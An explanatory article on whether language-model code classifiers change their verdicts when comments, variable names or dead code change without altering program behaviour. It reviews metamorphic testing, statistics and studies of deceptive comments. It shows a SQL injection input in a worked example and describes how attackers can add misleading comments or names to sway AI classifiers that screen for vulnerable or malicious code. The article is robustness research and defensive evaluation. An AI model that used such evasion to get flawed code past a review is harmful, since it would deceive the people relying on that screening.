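# Judging what code does versus what it says: how language model classifiers respond to comments, names and dead code

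## What a program does and what its text says

Source code is the text in which programmers write software. Much of what people read in it has no effect on what the program does when it runs, such as comments, variable names and code that is never executed. Developers now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, to review code changes, look for security holes and screen for malicious software. A model in that role is a code classifier, which labels code as, for example, safe, vulnerable or malicious.

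A classifier is asked to judge what a program does, but often has only the program's text as evidence. A false comment or a flattering variable name might change its verdict, though neither should. Testing for this requires knowing which parts of the text don't affect the program's behavior, and identifying them is slightly harder than it seems.

### From text to behaviour

Before Python runs a file, a lexical analyser cuts its text into tokens, the smallest units of the language, such as names, numbers, strings and operators. A parser assembles the tokens into statements and expressions, which the interpreter then carries out. Comments are dropped during lexical analysis. According to Python's *Lexical analysis*, the chapter of the official reference on this step, they "are ignored by the syntax", and a line that holds only a comment yields no token. Python uses the spaces at the start of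 a line to work out which statements belong together, but extra spaces between tokens make no difference.

Names reach the parser, but only as labels. If a programmer changes `total` to `x` everywhere in a program, each reference still leads to the same value. This is called alpha-renaming. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who built the Face/Off framework for testing models on renamed code, distinguish a name's nominal role in the program from its descriptive role for human readers. Consistent renaming changes only the descriptive role.

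The parser accepts dead code as part of the program's structure, but the code either never runs or produces a result that nothing uses. The simplest example is a block under `if False`.

In each of these cases, the program after the edit is equivalent to the program before it. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines two bodies of code C and C′ as observationally equivalent, written C ≡ C′, if on every possible input they return the same value or raise the same exception, produce the same externally observable effects, and either both halt or both run forever. The definition does not include speed, so a slower program can be equivalent to a faster one. The relation is transitive (if C ≡ C′ and C′ ≡ C″, then C ≡ C″), so even a long chain of such edits produces a program equivalent to the original.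 An edit that preserves equivalence is a behaviour-preserving change, which research papers call a "semantics-preserving transformation".

Two programs that match on a thousand inputs may still not be equivalent, because the definition covers every possible input and a difference on one input rules equivalence out. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs.

Inert text, then, is any part of the source that someone can change or remove without changing what the program does when it runs.

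### One function in four versions

The documentation for Python's sqlite3 module, which connects programs to a small database, warns against building queries out of pieces of text. The function below builds one that way to look up a share by the ticker symbol a user has typed in. The object that passes queries to the database is `cur`. Version A is the bare code.

```python
def find(cur, symbol):
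    part = "'" + symbol + "'"
    sql = "SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = " + part
    cur.execute(sql)
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Version B adds a comment, and the comment is false.

```python
def find(cur, symbol):
    # This query is safe.
    part = "'" + symbol + "'"
    sql = "SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = " + part
    cur.execute(sql)
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Version C has no comment but gives the two local variables misleading names.

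```python
def find(cur, symbol):
    escaped_symbol = "'" + symbol + "'"
    safe_query = "SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = " + escaped_symbol
    cur.execute(safe_query)
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Version D goes back to the plain names and puts an unreachable branch in front.

```python
def find(cur, symbol):
    if False:
        cur.execute("SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = ?", (symbol,))
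        return cur.fetchall()
    part = "'" + symbol + "'"
    sql = "SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = " + part
    cur.execute(sql)
    return cur.fetchall()
```

With an ordinary input such as `ABC`, all four send the database a query for the rows whose symbol is `'ABC'`, and all is well. The documentation's own example of a harmful input is `' OR TRUE; --`. In version A, the second line puts a quotation mark on either side of it, so that `part` becomes `'' OR TRUE; --'`. The third line then produces this query:

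```sql
SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = '' OR TRUE; --'
```

The user's quotation mark has closed the one that the program opened, so what the programmer meant as a search value has become part of the command. The database now looks for rows where the symbol is empty or TRUE holds, which is every row. The semicolon ends the command, and the two hyphens begin a comment in the query language, so the database skips the stray quotation mark at the end. The function returns the whole table. Security engineers call this flaw SQL injection. An input like this one, together with the run it triggers, is a witness because it shows the program doing what someone claims it does.

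Versions B, C and D all return the whole table, just as version A does. The parser receives the same tokens from version B as from version A. In version C, `escaped_symbol` holds the same unescaped string that `part` held, and `safe_query` holds the same dangerous query. In version D, the `if False` branch never runs, and the remaining four lines are the same as version A.

The dead branch in version D contains the correct fix, but the fix has no effect because the branch never runs. Its question mark is a placeholder, and the program passes the user's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value and never as part of the command. If the branch ran, the harmful input would only match a share whose ticker was that exact string.

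The size of an edit to a program's text is no guide to the size of its effect. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, point out that code is semantically brittle. Swapping two arguments of a function can drastically change its meaning, whereas a reader of English would still understand a sentence with a comparable slip. Larger edits can also have no effect. Version D adds two statements to version A and behaves the same, but deleting `if False:` and unindenting two lines would close the hole.

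### When inert text is not inert

Comments, names and dead code usually don't affect what a program does, but the exceptions matter in experiments that assume they never do.

One kind of Python comment affects the program. If a comment on the first or second line of a file declares a character encoding, the lexical analyser uses that encoding to decode the whole file. Deleting the comment can change the program's strings or stop it from loading.

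Docstrings are a larger exception. A docstring is text that stands as the first statement of a function, class or file, and to a human reader it looks like a comment. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001) sets out the convention. Python keeps the docstring at run time in an attribute called `__doc__`, and a script can print it as its usage message when someone runs it with the wrong arguments. OpenAI's library for building agents (language models that work in many steps with tools) lets a programmer turn an ordinary function into a tool, and takes the descriptions of the tool and its arguments from the docstring. Editing that docstring changes the information the agent's model has when it picks a tool.

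Names affect what a program does when something outside the renamed code relies on them. Callers in Python may pass an argument by name, so a new parameter name would break a call such as `find(cur, symbol="ABC")` in another file. Version C therefore keeps `symbol`. A leading underscore keeps a name out of `from module import *`, and Python rewrites names that start with two underscores inside a class. Programs can also inspect their own variables and structure while they run, which is called reflection, and renaming a variable will affect a program that looks it up by name.

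Reflection also means that code that never runs can alter behaviour. An unused variable still appears when a function lists its local variables, and an uncalled method still appears when code in a class inspects the class's contents, as happens in some popular frameworks. Dead code placed before a docstring would leave `__doc__` empty, because a docstring must come first. Mahmud and colleagues therefore insert their dead code after the docstring. They also skip any function that inspects its local variables.

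Their renaming tool is equally conservative. It skips function names, parameters, imported names and any variable passed to a function as an argument. That last rule would exclude `sql` in the running example, even though renaming it is harmless. The caution makes sense because they rewrite thousands of places in a repository at a time, so a rule that fails only in rare cases will eventually fail. To check the result, they applied each of their 14 kinds of edit, one kind at a time, at every eligible place in three Python projects and reran about 43,000 tests. No test outcome changed. Tests cover only some inputs, so this supports equivalence but doesn't prove it.

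The four versions of `find` avoid all of these traps, provided that no other code inspects the function's internals.

### How a language model reads the same file

A program called a tokeniser cuts the whole file, comments as well as function calls, into short chunks of characters. A language model receives these chunks rather than the parser's output. The chunks are called tokens, but they are not the same as the tokens of Python's lexical analyser. The model uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for each possible next token.

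A verdict is one such continuation. Let q be the instruction to the model, such as to state whether a function is vulnerable, and let x be the code, including every comment, name and dead branch. The verdict comes from the distribution p(verdict | q, x). Versions A and B of `find` are the same input to the parser but different inputs to the model, so p(vulnerable | q, A) need not equal p(vulnerable | q, B). A model may well treat the two versions alike, but only because it learned to do so in training.

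Today's general-purpose models mostly read the file as it stands, but other designs also draw on the program's structure. *Bringing Structure to Naturalness* (2025) describes most earlier statistical work on code as modelling predictability token by token, with methods that exploit the order of the tokens. It also covers systems such as code2seq, which works with paths through the syntax tree, the branching structure that a parser builds. GraphCodeBERT, one of the models that Shen and colleagues tested, takes in the text along with information about how values flow between variables.

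Almost 70% of the characters in code belong to identifiers, the names that programmers choose for variables, functions and other elements, according to a figure that Allamanis and colleagues cite. Programmers cannot freely change all of these names, since many belong to libraries, but descriptive text clearly takes up more of a program than operators and keywords do.

### Why names and comments are usually right

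A model trained on ordinary code can be expected to rely on names, because in ordinary code they are good evidence of what a program does. The background is the naturalness hypothesis. As Allamanis and colleagues state it, software is a form of human communication, large collections of it have statistical properties similar to those of natural language, and toolmakers can exploit those properties. The first evidence came from Hindle and colleagues, who applied to code a simple language model that predicts each word from the few before it. The model worked surprisingly well, and code proved even more predictable than prose.

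*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) puts the gap at roughly 2 to 5 bits. Each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates for what comes next, so a gap of 2 bits reduces that number by a factor of 4 and a gap of 5 bits by a factor of 32. The gap persisted across five programming languages, three human languages and three types of language model, even though code has the larger vocabulary because programmers keep inventing names.

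*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) examines the link between how predictable a program's text is and how well that text predicts the program's behaviour. It describes code as combining two channels. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer executes. The natural-language channel, mainly identifiers and comments, explains the purpose of that execution to people, and the computer ignores it.

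They borrow their formal picture from the study of human language. A developer has a meaning m in mind and writes a text l to express it. Once the compiler and platform are fixed, l has one interpretation for the machine, with probability 1. A human reader rarely works through every statement and usually guesses the meaning from cues, which gives a probability distribution p(m′ | l) over possible meanings m′. The cues come from names, comments and familiar ways of arranging code. Someone who sees a function called `quicksort` assumes it sorts a list and moves on, which is far less work than stepping through the algorithm. Good names raise the probability that the reader infers m, and strange ones lower it.

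Developers know that people will read their code, not least because they have to reread it themselves. They choose the implementation and the names together, with both the computer and human readers in mind, so the two constrain each other and mostly agree. A mismatch is often a sign of a mistake, such as an outdated comment or a developer's misunderstanding of what the code does. Casalnuovo and colleagues propose looking for bugs by searching for such mismatches. They also cite AsDroid, a system that found malicious behaviour in Android apps by comparing the text on their screens with what the apps then did, such as sending text messages.

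Some training methods directly use the distinction between what code does and how it is written. *NatGen* (2022) rewrote code into equivalent but unnatural forms and trained a model to turn it back into what a developer would have written. A model can learn from this which text normally goes with which behaviour, and misleading text would exploit that same knowledge.

Shen and colleagues likewise regard reliance on names as expected and often beneficial. Sometimes a reader can hardly do without them. If `find` passed the user's input through a function called `escape`, defined in a file that the model has not seen, the name would be the best available evidence of what happens to the input, though not proof.

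A program's text correlates with its behaviour because most programmers want readers to understand their code. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that analysis tools take hints from names and comments, but only in "a non-adversarial setting". A classifier that screens for malicious code has to judge the work of programmers who don't want to be understood, and they can write any comments they like without changing how the program runs.

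### Vulnerable, malicious, against policy

"Unsafe" can mean at least three things when someone applies it to code, and inert text bears on them differently.

Code is vulnerable if some input makes it do harm that its owner did not intend, so vulnerability depends on the code's behaviour. The input traced above proves that `find` is vulnerable in all four versions, regardless of its author's character or the comment in version B.

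Code is malicious if its author means it to harm or deceive the people who run it, and behaviour alone does not always show intent. A program that erases a disk may be sabotage or a utility that the user asked for, and the code could be identical in both cases. The flaw in `find` might be a careless mistake, or an insider might have left it there deliberately as a way back in. In such cases, the text can be evidence of intent. If whoever wrote version B knew that the comment was false, the comment is a sign of bad faith, even though it is no guide to whether the query is safe.

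Code violates a usage policy if it breaks the rules that a company sets for its service, such as a code-hosting site or an AI model. Whether it does depends on how the rules are worded and often on who is doing what. Even text that cannot run can break a rule. For example, a rule against publishing passwords applies to a password in a comment. Code can also be vulnerable without breaking any sensible rule. The Python documentation prints an injectable query in full, under a warning never to write one.

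## When a verdict should ignore the text, and how that is tested

A code classifier is invariant if it always gives equivalent programs the same verdict. If f(P) stands for the verdict on program P, the condition is

f(P) = f(Q) whenever P ≡ Q.

For a language model, the condition becomes p(verdict | q, P) = p(verdict | q, Q), so an invariant model would be equally likely to flag `find` with or without the false comment.

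Invariance alone doesn't make a classifier good, since one that calls every program safe is perfectly invariant but finds no flaws. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (2017) gives a version of Rice's theorem in which a procedure that always finishes, and never separates equivalent programs (those that compute the same function), must put all programs in a single class. So a useful classifier, which always answers and flags some programs but not others, will treat some pair of equivalent programs differently.

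Researchers settle for invariance under specific edits, such as deleting comments or renaming local variables. This is achievable; for example, a classifier that strips out every comment before reading the code is exactly invariant to comments.

### When invariance is the right demand

Whether code is vulnerable depends on what it does in a particular setting. `find` exposes the table only if an attacker can choose `symbol`. If every caller passes a ticker from a fixed list, harmful input never reaches it. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) found that in the most popular datasets for machine-learning vulnerability detectors, functions labeled "vulnerable" were often vulnerable only because of how other code called them, and functions labeled "safe" would often be vulnerable if called differently. Nine in ten papers in the field had nonetheless evaluated models on single functions in isolation.

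The condition should therefore include the setting s, so that f(P, s) = f(Q, s) for equivalent P and Q. When the input is a single function, it doesn't include s, and a comment about the callers may be the only clue to it, so giving that comment some weight is reasonable. If the input also includes the callers, the comment is no longer needed.

A verdict on malice should not be strictly invariant to the text, because the text can be evidence of intent. The disk-erasing program is an ordinary utility if its documentation warns users, but if the documentation describes the same code as a photo viewer, the author is deceiving the people who run it. A good classifier should tell these versions apart, and it can do so without trusting the author by comparing the documentation with what the code does. It should trust claims it can't check this way, such as a statement that the author has permission,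 only as much as it trusts the author.

### What a comment is worth as evidence

Even for vulnerability, a model rarely knows for certain what a program does, so a comment can reasonably shift its estimate. How far, and in which direction, depends on who writes such comments. Suppose that 10% of the programs a classifier receives are unsafe, and that 20% of the safe ones carry a comment marking them as reviewed. If a share u of the unsafe programs carries the same comment, Bayes' rule gives

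P(unsafe | comment) = 0.1u / (0.1u + 0.9 × 0.2).

The table works this out for 1,000 programs, of which 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe.

| Share of unsafe programs with the comment | Unsafe programs with it | Safe programs with it | Risk given the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 180 | 5/185 ≈ 2.7% |
| 20% | 20 | 180 | 20/200 = 10% |
| 60% | 60 | 180 | 60/240 = 25% |

The first row shows what one would hope for among honest programmers. Reviewers catch flaws, so reviewed code is safer, and a classifier that ignored the comment would lose useful evidence. A missing comment raises the risk slightly, from 10% to 11.7%. In the second row, the comment is not evidence either way. In the third, it is a warning sign, because people with something to hide use it more often than others do.

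A classifier that learns from code like that in the first row and is then used on code like that in the third will estimate the risk at 2.7% for programs when a quarter of them are unsafe. The classifier can itself cause this shift, because attackers who discover that it relies on the comment have a reason to add one.

All three figures assume that the reader is unsure what the program does. If the reader has a witness, the probability that the program is vulnerable is 1, regardless of u. The comment served only as a substitute for analysing the code. The case for invariance is strongest where the code's authors have a motive to mislead or where the classifier could have analysed the code itself.

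### Testing without an answer key

Testing most software requires an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. For a code classifier, that means knowing whether each program really is safe. Metamorphic testing avoids this requirement. *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, introduced the method and proposed using a test that a program has already passed to construct further tests. For example, few people know the sine of 1.3 offhand, but the sine of x always equals the sine of π − x, so a program that computes different sines for the two is wrong about at least one.

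Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, divide the method into four steps. For a code classifier, they work as follows:

1. The tester picks a source program x₁.
2. The tester applies a behaviour-preserving change t to get a follow-up program x₂ = t(x₁).
3. The classifier judges both.
4. The tester checks whether the outputs stand in the required relation, in this case f(x₁) = f(x₂).

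A model that flags version A of `find` but calls version B safe fails the test, and the tester can see this without knowing that the function is vulnerable. A pass is less informative, because a model that calls both versions safe also passes, even though both are vulnerable. Where reliable labels exist, testers can also record whether the edit moved the verdict towards or away from the right answer.

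Accuracy on a labelled benchmark cannot replace such a test. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* reports that a classifier can score highly on standard datasets using only word counts, which contain no information about the order of statements or what they do.

### Whether the edits really preserve behaviour

In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies from 2019 to September 2024 and counted 121 kinds of edit. Identifier renaming appeared in 86.5% of the studies and dead code in 64.5%, but only four studies changed comments. The review suggests that testers may have passed over comments because they seem to have no bearing on meaning. That is a poor reason to leave them out when testing a language model. The studies also focused on older, specialised models, with CodeBERT appearing in 15 studies and GitHub Copilot in one, so the review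 is a better guide to methods than to how current models behave.

Not every edit in the catalogue is safe to use. Under the definition of equivalence used here, a program that prints extra output is not equivalent to the original, but several studies inserted print statements on the grounds that the output was irrelevant to the program's logic.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, tried to reuse published code edits meant to preserve a program's behavior. They collected 94 kinds of edit from 28 publications. Nine publications had not shared their code, and most of the others were for the wrong programming language or offered only one edit. That left four publications with 39 edits for C and C++. They applied each edit to functions from Devign, a standard vulnerability dataset, and inspected up to 20 results for each by hand. They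 found that 23 of the 39 edits changed the behavior of at least one function.

One faulty edit moved the declaration of a loop counter inside the first loop that used it, so a second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed. A renaming tool did not account for functions that contain assembly code. An edit failed the check if a single example went wrong, so many of the 23 that failed may work most of the time. Some also came from projects with different aims, such as disguising who wrote a program. Still, a tester who trusted the published descriptions would have used more broken edits than sound ones.

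Hort and colleagues then tried the 16 remaining edits on two older models that other researchers had trained to detect vulnerabilities. The verdicts changed in 49% of cases, split almost evenly between changes to "vulnerable" and changes to "not vulnerable". Both models had classified fewer than 65% of the original functions correctly, on a dataset where always answering "not vulnerable" would score about 54%. Many of their verdicts on the original functions were therefore probably close to guesses.

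If an edit accidentally removes the flaw, the tester will count a classifier's correct change of verdict to "safe" as a failure. To check an edit to comments, it is enough to confirm that the lexical analyser produces the same tokens before and after, apart from the special cases of docstrings and encoding declarations. Structural edits are harder to check. Mahmud and colleagues give the example of swapping the two sides of `a + b`, which is harmless for numbers but changes the order in which strings are joined. One of their loop edits adds a call to Python's built-in function `next`, which could run the wrong function if the file defines its own `next`.

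Running a project's tests catches many such mistakes, but ordinary tests seldom trigger security flaws, so in a vulnerability study the tester should also replay the witness to confirm that it still works. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) model their edits on real changes in projects' histories. They replay the witness as well as inputs from 48 hours of fuzzing, the automatic generation of test inputs, but acknowledge that even this does not guarantee equivalence.

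Another option is to use simpler code. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that automated edits to real projects risk accidentally altering the vulnerability, because those projects have long chains of function calls. The experiment therefore used small, self-contained programs that a compiler and a human reader could check. Results on such programs may not carry over to large projects.

### Counting changed verdicts

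Suppose a tester shows a model 200 vulnerable functions, each in original and edited form. The model may flag both forms of a function, neither, only the original, or only the edited one. A pair is discordant if the model flags just one form, and only discordant pairs affect the difference between the two detection rates.

McNemar's test measures whether the split between the two kinds of discordant pair is more uneven than chance would explain. If the edit made no difference to the detection rate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. Suppose the model loses 10 detections after the edit and gains none. The probability of a split that uneven by chance, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. If the model instead loses 12 and gains 11, the split is as even as 23 pairs allow, so p = 1 and there is no evidence that the edit lowers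 detection.

Pairing each original function with its edited version makes the test far more sensitive. For example, losing 10 detections out of 200 could lower the detection rate from 75% to 70%. A standard test that treats the originals and the edited functions as unrelated groups gives p ≈ 0.26 for that fall, so the tester would dismiss a real effect.

In total, 23 verdicts changed, so the 12 to 11 split doesn't show that the edit had no effect. The edit may have raised some verdicts and lowered others, or the model may give inconsistent answers even without an edit. McNemar's test can't distinguish these two explanations.

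*AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system that looks for exploitable flaws in the software of AI agents. The researchers tested it before and after renaming functions, classes and variables, removing comments and docstrings, and moving files. Of 60 paired runs, 39 succeeded both times, 15 failed both times, four succeeded only before the changes and two only after. The success rate fell from 71.7% to 68.3%, which the paper takes to indicate limited dependence on names and comments. The difference is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.69), but the data are also consistent with a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of 5 percentage points to a loss of 11, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 60 runs cover only 20 tasks, with three runs each.

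Such calculations are less common than they should be. Asgari and colleagues found that studies in their review rarely reported confidence intervals or tested for statistical significance.

### Running the same code twice

A language model can give different verdicts on the same code. It normally picks each token partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can change the output. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reran a safety classifier for agent skills, which are add-on packages for agents, with nothing changed, and 11 of 200 verdicts came out different.

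Other measurements of consistency between runs vary widely. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an agent judged 8,115 possible flaws in the image library Pillow ten times each. It reached the same verdict every time on 93.1% of them and contradicted itself outright on 6.3%. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), where models had to recognise tests that pass and fail unpredictably, up to 25% of the labels differed between two repetitions. No model in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gave consistent results across three identical runs, though Gemini came close.

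The instability is uneven because some cases are borderline, and almost any disturbance can change their verdicts. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, used that scanner's findings as its reference list. Of the listed flaws that models found at all, 85% were reported in all five identical scans, compared with only 14% of the extra problems they reported. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, rewording the prompt changed 18 of 200 verdicts, and seven of those were among the 11 that had changed on a plain rerun.

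A rerun of the unchanged input is an essential control, because without it the 18 changed verdicts would look like clear evidence that wording matters. Comparison with the rerun shows that the evidence is weak, since 11 verdicts changed only with the new wording and four changed only on the rerun (p ≈ 0.12).

Randomness distorts results most when a tester keeps only the cases that the model first got right, on the grounds that a model can't lose a detection it never made. Suppose a model catches each of 1,000 flaws with probability 0.8, independently on every run. It catches about 800 on the first run, and if it sees those 800 again, unchanged, it will miss about 160. A tester who had edited a comment between the runs would wrongly conclude that the edit caused those misses. If the tester had kept all 1,000 flaws, the second run would also catch about 160 of the 200 that the first run missed,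 and these new detections would offset the new misses.

The size of the false effect depends on how the model's randomness is spread across flaws. If pᵢ is the probability of catching flaw i, the expected share of first-run catches that the model misses on an unchanged rerun is 1 − E[p²]/E[p]. This share is 20% if every pᵢ is 0.8, but zero if the model always catches 80% of the flaws and never catches the rest. The detection rate is 80% in both cases, so a tester needs repeated runs to tell them apart.

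*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can arise in a careful study. The researchers asked seven models to fix bugs in Java programs, using ten prompts for the original version of each bug and ten for an edited version. Their main comparison covers only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in the original version. For StarCoder2, the weakest model, that left 36 bugs, and its success rate on them fell from 13.9% for the original versions to 6.1% for the edited ones.

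If a model has a 5% chance of fixing a bug on each prompt, the bug enters the comparison only if the model fixes it at least once in ten prompts. The average recorded rate for such bugs is therefore about 12.5%. Ten fresh prompts on the unchanged bug would give a rate of 5% on average, a fall of 7.5 percentage points, which is almost as large as StarCoder2's whole drop. The filter matters much less for bugs that a model usually fixes, and so less for a model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell from 77.3% to 72.4%.

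The remedy is to choose the cases with one set of runs and measure the baseline with another. Zhu and colleagues selected tasks that an agent had already solved, then ran the agent again on the unchanged code. It succeeded only 63.3% of the time, partly because the two rounds used different settings. Anyone who had assumed a baseline of 100% would have blamed the edits for the whole shortfall. Mahmud and colleagues ran their agents 20 times on each unchanged repository for the same reason.

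### Average case and worst case

Many edits leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and a classifier may still give the correct verdict after most of them. Average-case robustness is the share of correct verdicts on edited versions drawn at random from a stated distribution. Worst-case robustness means that the verdict stays correct for every permitted version.

How edits are chosen determines whether an experiment measures their average effect or approaches the worst case. The simplest experiments reviewed by Asgari and colleagues apply fixed or random edits without looking at the model's response, which gives an average. Others search for harmful edits, guided by the model's confidence or by gradients, which indicate how sensitive its output is to each part of the input. Searches come closer to the worst case but can't establish it, because a better search might find a more damaging edit.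 Mahmud and colleagues sample versions at random and describe their results as lower bounds on the harm an adversary could do by picking the worst ones.

For a tool that reviews a company's own code, the average is probably the more useful figure. It is less useful for malware screening, because attackers can try many versions and need only one that works.

A search for edits that fool the classifier can also succeed by chance. With the model that catches each flaw 80% of the time, ten submissions of the same unchanged code will produce at least one miss with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A search that tries up to ten useless edits and stops at the first miss would therefore appear to succeed just as often. This is a weakness in the classifier, because an attacker who can keep resubmitting needs only one miss, but it isn't evidence that the text swayed the model. To find out whether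 it did, the tester has to run the successful version and the original several more times.

Averages can also hide large changes in individual cases. On GitBug-Java, a collection of recent bugs, De Koning and colleagues found that GPT-4o did slightly better overall on the edited versions, but its success rate on one bug fell from 90% to 50%. With ten prompts per version, a fall that large could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). GPT-4o-mini's fall from 100% to 30% on another bug is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.003, or 0.05 after adjusting for its being the worst of 15 bugs).

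### Code that the model has seen before

A drop in performance after an edit may also come from memorisation. If a benchmark was in a model's training data, the model may recall the answer when it recognises the code, and an edit can break that recognition. The drop then shows that the original score was too high, but not how the model would treat names and comments in unfamiliar code.

De Koning and colleagues designed their study to look for this. They edited code from two collections of bugs, using renamings and small structural changes such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. All seven models did worse after the edits on Defects4J, the older collection, whose bugs were public long before the models were trained. The drops ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points. On GitBug-Java, which dates from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o showed no average drop, and GPT-4o-mini's drop of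 8.7 points was not statistically significant.

They also measured how familiar the original code was to four open models, using negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the text in the file. A low value means the text is easy for the model to predict. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, greater familiarity went with larger drops. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.40, and three of the four were statistically significant.

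This makes memorisation a plausible part of the explanation, but there are other possibilities. The models could fix only 15 to 37 of the GitBug-Java bugs, too few to rule out a modest drop. Code can be easy to predict because it is conventional, even if the model has never seen it. For three of the four models, the drop was also larger again on the least familiar code, which memorisation wouldn't explain. The GitBug-Java bugs date from just before the end of the three models' training data, so some may have been in it.

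Memory could also hide a weakness, because a model that still recognises a famous bug after a few renamings may answer correctly from recall and look robust. In either case, testers get a cleaner measurement from code newer than the model's training data. Such code is hard to keep in supply, because people copy bug fixes into blogs, papers and other repositories, and the next model trains on those.

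## Experiments that change only the comments

The effect of comments on a language model depends heavily on the model's task. In the most direct experiment on finding security flaws, false comments made almost no difference on average, but comments have often changed the verdicts of models that grade code as correct or incorrect.

### One hundred vulnerable programs

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability. Fifty are in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, and they cover 91 types of flaw. Static analysis tools, which check code against rules without running it, detected each flaw.

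Every program came in a bare version and four commented versions. The comments were accurate (with a warning about the flaw), neutral, subtly wrong about what the code did, or openly deceptive. The deceptive comments made claims that would reassure a reviewer, such as that someone had already approved the code or that a safeguard elsewhere dealt with the risk. The first 30 programs also came in three versions with more elaborate deception, for a total of eight versions each.

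Five commercial models judged all the variants under three different instructions. Three open models, which anyone can download, judged only the bare and deceptive variants under the standard instruction. The models made 9,366 evaluations in total. Thornton counted a flaw as detected if the model's response contained at least one keyword from a list for that flaw.

The table compares the bare and deceptive versions under the standard instruction. A lost detection is a flaw the model caught only in the bare version, and a gained detection is a flaw it caught only in the deceptive version.

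| Model | Detected, bare | Detected, deceptive comments | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

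No detection rate moved by more than about five points, and no change was statistically significant (the smallest p was 0.22). The five commercial models together lost 14 detections and gained 13. A rough 95% interval for their average change is about 2 points either way, though this is slightly too narrow because all five judged the same programs.

The milder comments had small effects too. Accurate comments pointed out the flaw, yet they raised the commercial models' detection rates by at most 3 points. Subtly wrong comments lowered the rate for all five, by 1 to 4 points. The drop could be real, but differences this small could also be chance.

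### Why elaborate deception seemed to backfire

The commercial models appeared to find 2 to 11 points more flaws in code with the elaborate comments than in bare code. Repeated mentions of security may make a model more likely to report flaws.

However, this comparison set the 30 programs with elaborate comments against the bare versions of all 100, and the flaws in those 30 were easier to catch. Thornton took the 30 in index order, and they happened to include no Java, the language in which the models found the fewest flaws. In bare code, the models caught 98.0% of the flaws in these 30 programs and 90.5% in the other 70. GPT-5.2 caught 93% of the flaws in the full bare set, 100% in the bare versions of the 30, and 100% in the versions with elaborate comments, so its apparent gain of 7 points came entirely from the choice of programs. Thornton points out that the effect almost disappears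 when each program is compared with its own bare version.

The same 30 programs are also a weak test of whether elaborate deceptive comments do harm. A model that catches all 30 flaws in code without comments would have to miss six of them once the comments were added, a fall of 20 percentage points, for McNemar's test to give a p-value below 0.05. The finding that elaborate comments mislead models no more than simple ones therefore rests on little data.

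### How far the null result reaches

The result is least certain for the open models. Llama 3.3 changed its verdict on 23 of the 100 programs, and a rough 95% interval for the effect of the comments runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 8. Thornton calculated that the experiment would almost certainly detect a 10-point fall, but the calculation assumes ten losses and no gains. Llama's verdicts changed about 11 times in each direction, so a 10-point fall would look more like 21 losses and 11 gains, which gives p ≈ 0.11. The data therefore can't establish Thornton's conclusion that weaker models resist deceptive comments as well as stronger ones do.

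Keyword scoring may also hide an effect. If a comment denies that the code has a certain flaw and the model repeats the denial, its response contains the name of the flaw and may count as a detection. This error can only occur in the commented version of a program, because the bare version has no comment to repeat. Applying the same keywords to both versions therefore doesn't cancel it out, although Thornton argues that it cancels scoring errors. Thornton's audit of 74 responses found one repeated denial among 14 responses to elaborate comments (7%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 21%), so this error could conceal a fall of several percentage points in the detection rate.

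Thornton ran each case once, reasoning that strong models answer almost identically every time at the low randomness setting used. Across the eight models, 101 verdicts differed between the bare and deceptive versions. Thornton did not rerun the unchanged code, so the study cannot show how many of those differences the comments caused.

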